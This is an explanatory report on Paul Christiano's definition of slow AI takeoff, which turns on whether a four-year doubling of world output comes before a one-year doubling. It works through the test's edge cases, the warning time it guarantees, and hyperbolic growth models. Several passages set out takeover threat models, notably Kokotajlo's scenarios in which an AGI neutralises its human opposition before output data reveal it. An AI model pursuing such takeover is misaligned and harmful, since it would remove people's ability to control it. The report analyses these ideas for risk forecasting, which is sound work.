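# Slow AI takeoff defined by output doubling times, and the warning it guarantees

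## What the definition says and why it was proposed

In the literature on AI risk, a takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In his blog post *Takeoff speeds* (24 February 2018), Paul Christiano gave a test for calling a takeoff slow. He predicted that world output would double over "a complete 4 year interval" at some point "before the first 1 year interval" that contains a doubling, and added that "we'll see an 8 year doubling before a 2 year doubling, etc." The takeoff is slow if this prediction holds, and fast if output doubles within a single year before any four-year doubling is complete.

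Christiano, an American researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, was then at the AI company OpenAI. He meant his sentence as a forecast, but it also tied the word "slow" to something people can count. Later writers have mostly used it as a definition. AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence on the future of AI, put the general form of the pattern in the title of its study *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes the whole sentence to explain the difference between slow and fast takeoff. People argue about the version with four years and one year, which this report calls "the four-year test".

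### Output and doubling times

World output, also called gross world product or world GDP, is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Its doubling time is the time it takes to double. If output grows by a constant fraction g each year and doubles in T years, then (1 + g)^T = 2, so g = 2^(1/T) − 1 and T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

| Doubling time | Annual growth | Place in the argument |
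|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% | Roughly the present pace of the world economy |
| 8 years | 9% | The longer doubling in Christiano's parenthesis |
| 4 years | 19% | The doubling that has to come first in a slow takeoff |
| 2 years | 41% | The shorter doubling in the parenthesis |
| 1 year | 100% | The doubling that has to come second |

The figure for the present pace is approximate. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, which corresponds to growth of 2.8% a year. The rates in the table are averages over the interval. For example, an economy that grows by 10%, 15%, 22% and 30% in four successive years doubles, at an average rate of about 19% a year.

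Even a slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards, and much faster than the spread of electricity. For output to double, the world has to add as much annual production as it had at the start. At 3% growth, that takes about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the present rate, and doubling in one year requires 100% growth, roughly another fivefold increase.

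Christiano defined slow takeoff by output because he expected incredibly powerful AI to speed up growth, among many other consequences, and he considered growth a good barometer for the others, including large military advantages. Output also has a unit and a published record, unlike intelligence, which earlier definitions used.

### What "slow" and "fast" meant before

The debate over takeoff speed began at least ten years before the test was proposed. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the agricultural or industrial revolution, with many inventions building on one another over decades. Yudkowsky expected a sudden leap once researchers had built human-like AI. That leap could last anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending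 on when one started counting. Without an agreed starting point, two people could give the same number of months and mean different events.

The best-known classes of takeoff speed come from *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. He measured takeoff from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at essentially all cognitive work. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, gives the equation behind these classes, in which the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). Bostrom argued that optimization power would rise as the machine began to improve itself,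 while recalcitrance would probably fall. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

The classes leave gaps, so a takeoff of three weeks fits none of them. Other writers drew the lines elsewhere. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counted months, weeks or days as fast and years or decades as slow. They gave two possible end points for the takeoff, either when AI far exceeds people in almost all areas or when it does almost all economically productive work. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, called a takeoff "hard" if it took minutes, hours or days and "soft" if it took many months or years, and remarked that no precise boundary separates the two. The labels still vary. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal argument for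 regulating AI, a slow takeoff takes years and a fast one takes months or even minutes.

If a machine took six months to get from human level to superintelligence, Bostrom would class the takeoff as moderate. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call it fast, as would *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, while Sarma would call it soft, or nearly so. This disagreement supports AI Impacts' description of the criteria for a takeoff as "generally ambiguous".

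Christiano's post began from a rather loose contrast between a breakthrough within a small group and a continuous acceleration spread across the broader economy or a large firm. This contrast mixes three questions: who does the work, whether progress jumps, and how long it takes. The four-year test drops the first question and replaces the other two with the requirement that a four-year doubling of output come before a one-year doubling. Applying the test doesn't require deciding on which day a machine became as intelligent as a person.

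### Two clocks that can disagree

The drawback of this definition is that Christiano's "slow" and Bostrom's "slow" refer to different quantities. Suppose that AI systems well short of human level spread through the economy and double world output between year 0 and year 4. A human-level system arrives in year 5 and a superintelligence in year 7, and during year 7 output doubles within twelve months for the first time. This takeoff is slow by the four-year test. Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, which here is two years, so he would call it moderate.

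If the passage from human level to superintelligence took three days instead, and the earlier years stayed the same, the takeoff would be fast in Bostrom's sense but still slow in Christiano's, because weaker systems had already doubled output. The definitions can also disagree in the other direction. A laboratory might take thirty years to get from human level to superintelligence while law or secrecy kept its systems out of the economy, then release everything at once. Bostrom would call this slow, but it would fail the four-year test if output doubled in the year after release with no earlier four-year doubling.

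Such splits arise when capability rises quickly inside laboratories before anyone deploys it, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models did the primary drafting of this RAND report, by its own account, but readers can check the point against the two definitions. The report treats the growth of capability and its spread through the economy as separate disputes, and it analyses takeoff mainly in terms of capability.

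Sarma insisted in 2017 that takeoff speed refers to the rate at which the systems' intelligence changes, not to the changes people perceive in the world around them, which are what Christiano's test measures. People use the term both ways. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines takeoff by capability, as the period from an "Automated Coder" to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports the group's estimate that this period would last 1.5 years at full speed. That would be a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale. The length alone isn't enough to tell whether it would be slow in Christiano's sense, which depends on how output changed before and during those eighteen months.

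From here on, "slow takeoff" means one that passes the four-year test and "fast takeoff" one that fails it.

### Why a slower takeoff means faster progress

Christiano summed up his view by saying that slower takeoff means faster progress. By his account, both camps agree that a superintelligent AI would change the world enormously, but they disagree about how much weaker AI will change it first. On the fast view, weaker systems may matter, but their effects will be tiny compared with those of the first real AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people do). On the slow view, weaker systems will already have transformed the world by the time AGI arrives, so progress in the years before it will be faster.

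He described the contrast in terms of growth rates. In the fast scenario, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% a year without stopping at 30%. Output doubles in 23 years at 3%, in about two years and eight months at 30%, and in less than eleven weeks at 3,000%. An economy that climbs through 20% and 30% over several years will complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins, while one that jumps straight from 3% to 3,000% will not.

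A hypothetical example shows where the "faster progress" comes from. Suppose superintelligence arrives in twenty years in each of two worlds. In the first, output grows by 3% a year until that date, reaching 1.6 times its present level after sixteen years. In the second, output grows by 3% a year for twelve years and then doubles in the next four, reaching 2.85 times its present level after sixteen years. The second world has the slow takeoff, and it is much richer and more disrupted than the first four years before superintelligence exists in either.

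The comparison works only because both worlds reach superintelligence on the same date. Yudkowsky, whose later exchange with Christiano is retold in the Astral Codex Ten essay, objected to this framing because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the large effects to come later, counting from today. He has a point, since someone who expects a fast takeoff in five years is predicting upheaval sooner than someone who expects a slow one in forty. But given the same date for superintelligence, the slow view still implies more change before that date. Yudkowsky also said the 3,000% figure was not his prediction, since he expects AI to kill everyone before statisticians could record it.

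For the middle stage, Christiano expected AI that could produce growth of something like 50% a year before there was AI powerful enough to produce 100%. He thought the gap between the two would likely be years, not months or decades. His reason was that a somewhat worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build and nearly as useful. Growth of 50% a year doubles output in about twenty months, much faster than the four-year doubling his test requires. The gap is therefore an additional expectation about a later period of faster growth, and a takeoff could pass the test without it.

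The expected speed of takeoff affects how people should prepare. Christiano pictured plans for AGI playing out in a world where everything was already going crazy. He thought his opponents pictured a world much like that of 2018, except that someone was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a slow takeoff makes the danger obvious before it is acute. Researchers can test systems slightly below human level and learn from the results, and governments have time to get involved. But ordinary political and economic competition then shapes the outcome, and no single party can steer it. If the takeoff is fast, the theory of how to make AI safe has to be ready in advance, without trial and error, though whoever builds the first AGI has full control of the process. People who expect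 a slow takeoff therefore have reason to put less effort into getting every technical detail right beforehand and more into being able to influence governments and companies.

### What Christiano did not claim

A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense can still end in an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. He thinks an explosion is very likely and expects it to lead to runaway growth. He disagrees with the fast view about what happens beforehand. He expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it, and to already have large effects.

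The Astral Codex Ten essay reports that Christiano gave fast takeoff a probability of about one third, so he is a gradualist only in comparison with people like Yudkowsky.

The test specifies the order of two intervals but not their dates, so a four-year doubling that began in 2030 would satisfy it as well as one that began in 2080. A person can therefore believe that AGI is close and takeoff will be slow, or that AGI is a century away and takeoff will be fast. Sarma and colleagues similarly observe that reaching AGI soon does not imply a discontinuous path from there to much stronger systems.

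The definition does not guarantee safety either. The Effective Altruism Forum post *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that slow takeoff, often treated as the safer option, seems more likely overall to lead to good outcomes, but that its features do not make it unambiguously safer. People would have to respond to the warning during the same economic, technological and social upheaval that provided it. World output could also double in four years, meeting the first half of the definition, without anyone having learned to control the systems responsible.

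The case for taking comfort in a slow takeoff thus depends on time, but the definition specifies only the lengths of two doublings and their order. This leaves open whether a takeoff that is slow in this sense could still go through its last and most dangerous stage in months. It also leaves open how much observable time the definition itself guarantees, apart from what its supporters expect on other grounds.

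## What the four-year test requires, and the least it guarantees

Christiano's sentence defines a test that can be run on a record of world output. Let Y(t) be the rate of output at time t, in inflation-adjusted dollars a year, and let s be the earliest time at which a one-year doubling begins, so that Y(s + 1) ≥ 2Y(s). The takeoff is slow if a four-year doubling had ended by s, which means that some time u satisfies Y(u + 4) ≥ 2Y(u) and u + 4 ≤ s. Otherwise, it is fast. The one-year and four-year periods can begin on any day, not only on 1 January.

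If output never doubles within a year, s does not exist and the test does not apply. For example, if growth rose to 30% a year and stayed there, there would be neither a slow takeoff nor a fast one under this definition.

The table applies the check to three invented series. Each starts from an index of 100 after a long period of 3% growth, and growth is even within each year.

| Start of year | Gradual | Late surge | Short run-up |
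|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 105 | 103 | 103 |
| 2 | 118 | 106 | 106 |
| 3 | 143 | 109 | 111 |
| 4 | 201 | 200 | 128 |
| 5 | 321 | 400 | 179 |
| 6 | 643 | 800 | 359 |
| Verdict | Slow | Slow | Fast |

In the gradual series, output doubles between the start of year 0 and the start of year 4, and the first one-year doubling begins at the start of year 5. The series passes the test with an interim of about a year, which is the time between the end of the first four-year doubling and the start of the first one-year doubling.

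The short run-up fails the test. Its first one-year doubling also begins at the start of year 5, but output is then only 1.74 times its level four years earlier. Output had grown by 15% and then 40% in the two preceding years, so a takeoff can fail the test and still give visible signs beforehand.

### Why "before" must mean before the year begins

"Before the first 1 year interval" could mean before that interval begins or before it ends. Only the first reading gives a usable test. Suppose that output never falls and that it doubles between s and s + 1. Output at s − 3 was no higher than at s, so

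Y(s + 1) ≥ 2Y(s) ≥ 2Y(s − 3).

The four years from s − 3 to s + 1 therefore contain a doubling too, and it ends no later than the one-year doubling does. If output grew at all during the first three of those years and then rose continuously, the four-year doubling finishes before the one-year doubling. In the short run-up, it finishes about eleven weeks into year 5, more than nine months before the one-year doubling ends. On the looser reading, this series would pass the test, and so would almost any other path on which output does not fall.

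Christiano's phrase "a complete 4 year interval" suggests the stricter reading, and others state it explicitly. AI Impacts asked whether the economy had always doubled in 4n years or less "before the beginning of the n year doubling". Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), which criticises the definition, also places the four-year doubling before the start of the one-year doubling. The Metaculus forecasting question *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) keeps Christiano's wording.

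A later Metaculus question, *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), is less careful because its title compares when the two doublings complete. Taken literally, this is the looser reading with both periods twice as long. The same proof applies, because output also at least doubles over the eight years ending with a two-year doubling, unless it fell earlier in that period.

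Falling output is also a problem for the strict reading. For each doubling, AI Impacts checked whether output had "at some point" already doubled in no more than four times as many years. Under that wording, an earlier doubling counts even if output later falls. This mattered in one historical case. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before that. AI Impacts did not count this as an exception, even though output declined between 1100 and 1300, because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200.

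A recovery could therefore satisfy the first half of the test. If a war halved world output and reconstruction restored it over four years, that would count as a four-year doubling under Christiano's wording, even with no new technology. The *Takeoff speeds report*, a study of how quickly AI could transform the economy, uses a different measure, the time growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year, and excludes growth from recovery after a disaster or war. The four-year test should have the same exclusion if it is to be used as evidence about AI.

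### The twelve-month minimum

The first four-year doubling ends at time E. In a slow takeoff, E comes no later than s, when the one-year doubling begins. The one-year doubling ends at s + 1, so it finishes at least one year after the four-year doubling does. The guarantee cannot be longer than one year, because E and s can coincide, leaving no interim between the doublings. This happens in the late surge, where the four-year doubling ends and the one-year doubling begins at the start of year 4.

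The comfort the twelve months offer depends on what can happen within them. The definition requires output to double over the year, but it doesn't limit how late in the year the increase comes. Suppose output grows modestly until a time X and then multiplies a thousandfold overnight. The first one-year window to contain a doubling ends at X, so it began at X − 1, when nobody could have noticed anything. For the takeoff to count as slow, a four-year doubling must have been complete by then.

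In an exchange with Christiano about the definition (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky described an extreme case of this kind. He expected growth to stay at 5% a year until everyone dies within seconds. He was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come first, provided that an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counted as the first one-year doubling. The takeoff would then clearly be fast, because output growing at 5% a year rises by only 22% in four years. But if what machines make after people are dead is not world output, no one-year doubling ever takes place and the test does not apply.

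By the same arithmetic, a slow takeoff rules out going from an economy that has never doubled in four years to a sudden explosion in less than twelve months. With perfect and instant statistics, people would have had at least a year in which they could have known that output had doubled within four years. They would not have known that the explosion was coming, because the start of a one-year doubling can be identified only later.

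### What calendar-year figures do to the minimum

So far Y(t) has meant the rate of output at a moment. National accounts usually give totals for whole calendar years, and if Y(t) is one of those totals, the twelve months of warning can shrink to zero.

Suppose that output totals for four successive years are 100, 103, 106 and 109. The fifth year would have brought 113, but on 1 December output jumps to eleven times its previous rate and stays there. With eleven months at the old rate and one at the new, that year's total is about 206, which is more than twice the first year's total but only 89% above the fourth's. The sixth year's total exceeds 1,200. In the annual totals, a four-year doubling runs from the first year to the fifth, and the first one-year doubling runs from the fifth to the sixth, so the takeoff passes the test. It fails if the test uses rolling windows, because output was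 growing 3% a year until it jumped elevenfold overnight.

This happens only if the date and size of the jump match. If output jumped to twenty times the old rate on the same day, the fifth year's total would be more than double the fourth's, and the takeoff would fail the test on both kinds of data. In a more likely case, a year's total completes a four-year doubling and the explosion starts the next day, on 1 January, before that total has been published. The annual figures would still show a slow takeoff, even though no time passed between the end of the doubling and the explosion. Quarterly or monthly figures would reduce the error.

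Twelve months is the minimum only if output is measured continuously, so a rule for settling bets or triggering policy has to state which kind of data it uses.

### Four years that look ordinary

A slow takeoff, as Christiano defines it, need not give people four years of extraordinary growth to react to, though it is natural to assume it would. The *Takeoff speeds report* explains the definition's appeal in a similar way, saying that AI has a moderately transformative impact for eight years before its massive effects begin. That describes a typical slow takeoff as its supporters imagine it, not the minimum the definition requires.

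In the late surge, output grows by 3% a year in years 0 to 2, as it does today, and then by 83% in year 3. Output therefore doubles over the four years, since 1.03³ × 1.83 is almost exactly 2. At the start of year 3, an observer looking only at output would have no reason to think that three of the four years of a historic doubling had already passed. Growth first becomes unusual in year 3, and the one-year doubling is complete at the start of year 5, so the whole acceleration takes two years.

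An eight-year doubling can hide its acceleration as well. Seven years at 3% followed by one at 63% are enough.

This back-loading is limited because growth in the last year has to stay below 100%. Otherwise that year would itself be the first one-year doubling, with no four-year doubling before it. But the increase can happen in less than a year. If output grew by 3% a year and then rose by 78% in a single day, that day would complete a four-year doubling. If ordinary growth then resumed for another year, an explosion could follow just over twelve months after the jump, and the takeoff would still pass the test. Nobody expects output to behave like this, but the example shows that the definition guarantees no more time from the first sign of acceleration than from the completion of the four-year doubling.

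A steadier acceleration may also take time to recognise. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one participant scaled a historical speed-up down to modern lengths of time. In this example, American output doubles in 15 years and then in seven, as growth rises from about 5% a year to about 10%. An observer would begin to suspect a new mode of growth only at the end of the seven years. A steady four-year doubling would require a rise from 3% to 19%, which would be harder to mistake for a good business cycle, so observers should recognise it well before the doubling is complete. A late surge would give them nothing to recognise until the final year.

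### What the test leaves open

The four-year doubling can end any length of time before the one-year doubling starts. Suppose that output doubles between 2030 and 2034, returns to 3% growth for thirty years and then explodes overnight in 2065. This takeoff still counts as slow because of a boom that ended three decades earlier. Christiano expected the two doublings to belong to one continuing acceleration, but his test requires only that the four-year doubling come first. The possibility is hypothetical for now, because no four-year doubling has happened yet. The shortest doubling of world output in the estimates listed in *Hyperbolic growth*, a post on the long-run history of output, took about 15 years and ended in 1975.

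The test also doesn't limit what happens after the first one-year doubling. Output could double again in a week, keep doubling once a year, or stop growing. If growth accelerates smoothly, each doubling takes less time than the one before, but the definition doesn't require smooth acceleration. The classification would be the same whether a takeoff took a decade or a day to go from annual to monthly doublings. This is a large omission for anyone worried about the late stage, the period from the start of the first one-year doubling onward.

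The definition also does not mention AI. The *Takeoff speeds report* argues that a marked acceleration of growth should be credited to AI if no other compelling cause is visible, though it allows for rare alternatives such as radical biotechnology. That inference is reasonable, but it is not part of the test. Even when AI is the cause, one cannot tell from output data how capable the most advanced systems are.

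Kokotajlo makes this last point with two scenarios. In one, new technology takes several years to spread widely enough to affect world output. Weaker AI systems become very profitable and alarm everyone, and there are smaller failures to learn from. A powerful AGI then arrives and needs only to neutralise its opposition, which it does before growth picks up. Research soon accelerates, and far more advanced machines exist by the time the older inventions have spread through the economy. Annual growth in output jumps from 3% to 300%, doubling output every six months, without a period at around 30%. This takeoff fails the four-year test, although Kokotajlo thinks it has most of the features people associate with a slow one.

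In the other scenario, a government requisitions the country's major computing centres and works with a leading technology company to scale up existing designs. This produces a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is clever enough to neutralise its opponents, and the world soon passes the point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent a catastrophe. But the system's expense, shortages of computing power and leftover restrictions keep it from transforming the economy quickly, so output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff passes the test, but its warning comes too late for people to act on.

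The scenarios are hypothetical, and Kokotajlo presents them as plausible rather than likely. They still show that the order of two doublings does not determine what AI can do when either begins.

### The four-to-one rule at every scale

The general rule requires output to complete a doubling in 4n years before it begins its first doubling in n years. The four-year test is the case n = 1, and Christiano's parenthesis about eight and two years is the case n = 2. Requiring the rule to hold for other values of n as well closes some of the gaps, some more fully than others.

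For n = 4, the rule adds no constraint. It requires a 16-year doubling before the first four-year one, and the 15-year doubling that ended in 1975 already meets that requirement. Growth could rise from 3% to 19% with no intermediate step without breaking the rule.

For n = 2, the rule excludes both the back-loaded growth of the late surge and the gradual series. In the late surge, the first two-year doubling begins early in year 2, before output has doubled within any eight-year period. In the gradual series, the first two-year doubling begins about seven months into year 2, a year before the first eight-year doubling is complete, about seven months into year 3. Growth that climbs through 12%, 22% and 40% accelerates too quickly to meet the eight-year condition, though it looks gradual next to a jump.

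A takeoff can also fail the test at n = 1 and pass it at n = 2. If output grows at just over 9% a year for ten years and then explodes overnight, an eight-year doubling is complete two years before the explosion, as the rule requires. But no four-year doubling has occurred by then, so this is a fast takeoff by the usual test. So the two Metaculus questions would differ even if both used the strict reading of "before".

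The *Takeoff speeds report* expresses Christiano's idea as the ratio between one doubling time and the next. In its example, successive doublings take 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, giving ratios of 3, 4 and 2. It calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow, and doesn't label the values in between. This scale is close to the general rule but doesn't match it exactly. The step from eight years to two counts as fast on the scale, but the example passes the four-year test if growth is steady within each doubling, because output more than doubles over the four years made up of the two-year doubling and the two years before it. The example also passes the eight-year version, but only just.

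For values of n below one, the rule limits the explosion itself. A one-year doubling must be complete before the first three-month doubling begins, a three-month doubling before the first doubling in about 23 days, and so on. This excludes a sudden jump altogether. A jump doubles output over an interval as short as one likes, and ordinary growth cannot supply the earlier, slightly longer doublings that the rule demands. The minimum time from the end of the first four-year doubling to an unlimited explosion becomes

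1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 years,

or sixteen months. A smooth curve on which output rises in proportion to 1/√(X − t) as t approaches X meets this limit exactly. Applying the rule at every scale below a year therefore forces growth to pass through a one-year doubling, then a three-month one, and so on down, but it adds only four months to the twelve that the original test guarantees.

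## How quickly the later doublings follow when growth keeps accelerating

The sixteen-month minimum assumes the most abrupt growth that the four-to-one rule allows at every scale. People who expect a slow takeoff usually have in mind a gentler, steady acceleration in which each doubling of world output takes somewhat less time than the last. The late stage of such a takeoff is still short. In the series of future doublings Christiano gives in *Hyperbolic growth*, output goes from its first four-year doubling to a six-month doubling in less than three years.

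### Christiano's series

| Length of doubling | Ends | Average annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 2025 | 3.5% |
| 10 years | 2035 | 7% |
| 5 years | 2040 | 15% |
| 2 years | 2042 | 41% |
| 1 year | 2043 | 100% |
| 6 months | June 2043 | 300% |

Christiano based the series on past doublings, which have mostly become shorter over two thousand years, and assumed that the acceleration would eventually resume. The dates are only illustrations, and he wrote that he had little idea whether the sequence would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. The intervals between doublings would be the same whenever it started. He admitted that extending the curve this way is speculative, but he thought it less speculative than extending forty years of slowing growth into the indefinite future.

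None of the listed doublings takes four years, but if growth is steady within each one, the first four-year doubling ends around the start of September 2040. The last forty months of the five-year doubling supply two thirds of that doubling, and the first eight months of the two-year doubling supply the rest. The first one-year doubling starts at the beginning of 2042, sixteen months after the four-year doubling ends, so the takeoff passes the four-year test.

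The series ends with an ellipsis after June 2043. If doubling times kept halving, the next doublings would take three months, six weeks, three weeks and so on, for a total of six months. Mathematically, output would become infinite at the start of 2044. A takeoff can therefore be slow by the four-year test and still go through doublings of one year, six months, three months and six weeks in less than two years.

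### The time left on a hyperbolic curve

Christiano's series is an example of hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the size of output. The simplest equation for it is

dY/dt = s·Y^(1+β),

where Y is output, s sets the overall pace and the exponent β measures how strongly growth responds to size. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, s·Y^β. If β is zero, the growth rate is constant and output grows exponentially. If β is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. For any β above zero, the solution is

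Y = [sβ(X − t)]^(−1/β),

which goes to infinity at a finite date X. The time left until X equals 1 divided by β times the current growth rate (continuously compounded). AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* provides a check on this formula, since it puts the divergence about 200 years away for an economy growing by 1% a year, which is what the formula gives for β = 0.5.

Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^β. The time left therefore shrinks by the factor r = 2^(−β), and the next doubling takes r times as long as the last. After a doubling that took D years, the following ones take Dr, Dr², Dr³ and so on, which add up to

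D·r/(1 − r).

If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, with r < 1, all the doublings after the four-year one take 4r/(1 − r) years in total. The one-year doubling and all those after it take 1/(1 − r) years. The time between the end of the four-year doubling and the start of the one-year doubling is the difference, (4r − 1)/(1 − r) years.

| β | r | Time left after the four-year doubling | Interim | Time left after the one-year doubling |
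|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.74 | 11.5 years | 7.6 years | 2.9 years |
| 0.55 | 0.68 | 8.6 years | 5.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 0.75 | 0.59 | 5.9 years | 3.4 years | 1.5 years |
| 1 | 0.50 | 4 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 2.2 years | 8 months | 7 months |
| 2 | 0.25 | 16 months | none | 4 months |

Christiano's series is close to the row for β = 1. Its doubling times halve at every step except one, where they fall from five years to two. This steeper drop shortens the interim from two years to sixteen months.

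A smooth hyperbola passes the four-year test if and only if β is at most 2. When β is 2, each doubling takes a quarter as long as the one before, so the one-year doubling begins just as the four-year doubling ends. When β is 3, the one-year doubling begins about seven months before the four-year doubling ends, so the takeoff is fast. A smooth curve with β below 2 satisfies the four-to-one rule at every scale. AI Impacts looked for past breaks of this rule in the historical record, and any such break would mean that growth had stopped following a curve of this kind.

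The late stage lasts 3.2 years until the divergence with β = 0.55, two years with β = 1 and sixteen months with β = 2. A very small exponent would stretch it much further, to about 29 years with β = 0.05. Even with β = 0.55, the first one-month doubling begins only about three months before the divergence. So the last and fastest part of a smooth slow takeoff takes months, and the exponent determines whether one or several years of very fast growth come before it.

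Smooth acceleration also means many years of rising growth before the four-year doubling is complete, which the definition doesn't guarantee. Annual growth reaches 5% about 16 years before that point if β is 1, 29 years before if β is 0.55, and 9 years before if β is 2. During the four-year doubling, growth climbs from about 15% to 23% a year if β is 0.55, and from about 10% to 45% if β is 2. People who think a slow takeoff would be hard to miss are usually assuming that growth accelerates this smoothly.

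### Where the exponent comes from

Growth accelerates when output feeds back into the factors that produce it. David Roodman, then an economist at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives an example in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills alone would double output, as if someone had built a second copy of the economy. Technology has also doubled, which doubles what each copy produces, so output rises to four units.

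In the next generation there is four times as much output to invest, so each input grows by four units instead of one. Each input triples from two to six, and output rises ninefold to 36. In the third generation, each input grows by 36 units, from six to 42, and output rises by a factor of 49. Technology causes the acceleration because many people can use the same idea at once. Farmers can use a better plough design on every field in the world, even though each plough works only one field at a time. If technology didn't respond to investment, doubling the other inputs would only double output.

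The exponent depends on how strong this feedback is, and the size of the economy over the last twelve thousand years gives some evidence of that strength. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) fitted a version of the hyperbolic equation to estimates of world output, which rise from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. He added random shocks at every moment, so a plague or a lucky invention could shift the whole later path. In his plain-language account, one simulated history explodes by 3000 BCE, while others still have not by 5000 CE.

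Roodman's preferred estimate of β is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The estimate ranges from 0.43 to 0.63 depending on whether he includes data from before 10,000 BCE and whether he uses yearly or ten-yearly figures after 1950. AI Impacts found, using a different series, that doubling the economy multiplied its absolute growth by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75, which corresponds to a β of 0.5 to 0.75. These estimates are all far below the boundary of 2. Roodman found an exponent near that boundary only for output per person (1.7, with a standard error of about 0.3), and the equation fit that series badly. In the median simulation, output per person became infinite by 6600 BCE.

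If the estimates for total output applied to an AI takeoff, the takeoff would pass the four-year test, with an interim of three to eight years and a late stage of two to four years. But the same fitted equation gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output and a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes. Roodman does not believe these results literally, but takes them as a sign that the system is unstable and could move a long way in either direction.

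### Growth since 1960

The world economy has not followed the curve for more than half a century. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by an average of 3.7% a year, whereas a curve with β = 0.55 that diverges in 2047 would have had growth of almost 7% in 2019. From 1960 onwards, each observation in Roodman's series falls lower in his model's predicted range than the one before. A commenter on *Hyperbolic growth* made a similar point using standard figures, in which growth fell from about 6% a year in the mid-1960s to about 3.5% three doublings later. The commenter thought this had never happened before and might mean that growth has already peaked. Christiano replied that he had used estimates that leave out the value of new kinds of goods and so show slower growth than the usual figures. He said he had not checked them closely and hoped that the basic picture would survive.

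Dates forecast from hyperbolic curves have tended to move later as new data arrive. In 1960, in what Roodman describes as a tongue-in-cheek forecast, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated world population to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote. His own model gives a median date of 2031 for infinite output when fitted to data through 2000, and 2047 when fitted to data through 2019.

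One explanation for the slowdown allows for growth to accelerate again. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) describes a loop in which more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as output rose. Capital and technology alone did not give increasing returns, and output per person in the leading economies has grown by roughly 2% a year since about 1900. AI systems that could replace people in production and research would restore the loop, because the economy could spend its extra output on more of them. Davidson judges growth above 30% a year by 2100 to be plausible but far from certain.

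If he is right, the flat decades are not evidence against a hyperbolic late stage. But they do remove the main reason to expect its exponent to be 0.55. That figure comes mostly from a time when new researchers had to be born and raised. A loop that runs through chip factories and power stations could have a higher or lower exponent, and raising it from 0.55 to 1 shortens the interim from five and a half years to two.

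The loop might also restart abruptly. Suppose growth jumps overnight from 3% to 30% a year and then follows a hyperbola with β = 0.55. Output completes a four-year doubling about two years after the jump, and the first one-year doubling begins 21 months later, so the interim is less than a third as long as on the smooth curve. The late stage still lasts 3.2 years, because its length depends only on the exponent from that point on. Estimating the interim, unlike estimating the late stage, therefore requires an assumption about how the acceleration begins.

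### Jumps between steady rates

The long acceleration in growth may never have happened. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little support for a hyperbolic trend in the data on premodern growth. As far as he could tell, the figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC in Michael Kremer's classic 1993 study of population go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but in his view a one-off transition from slow to faster growth explains this at least as well as a trend dating from the invention of farming.

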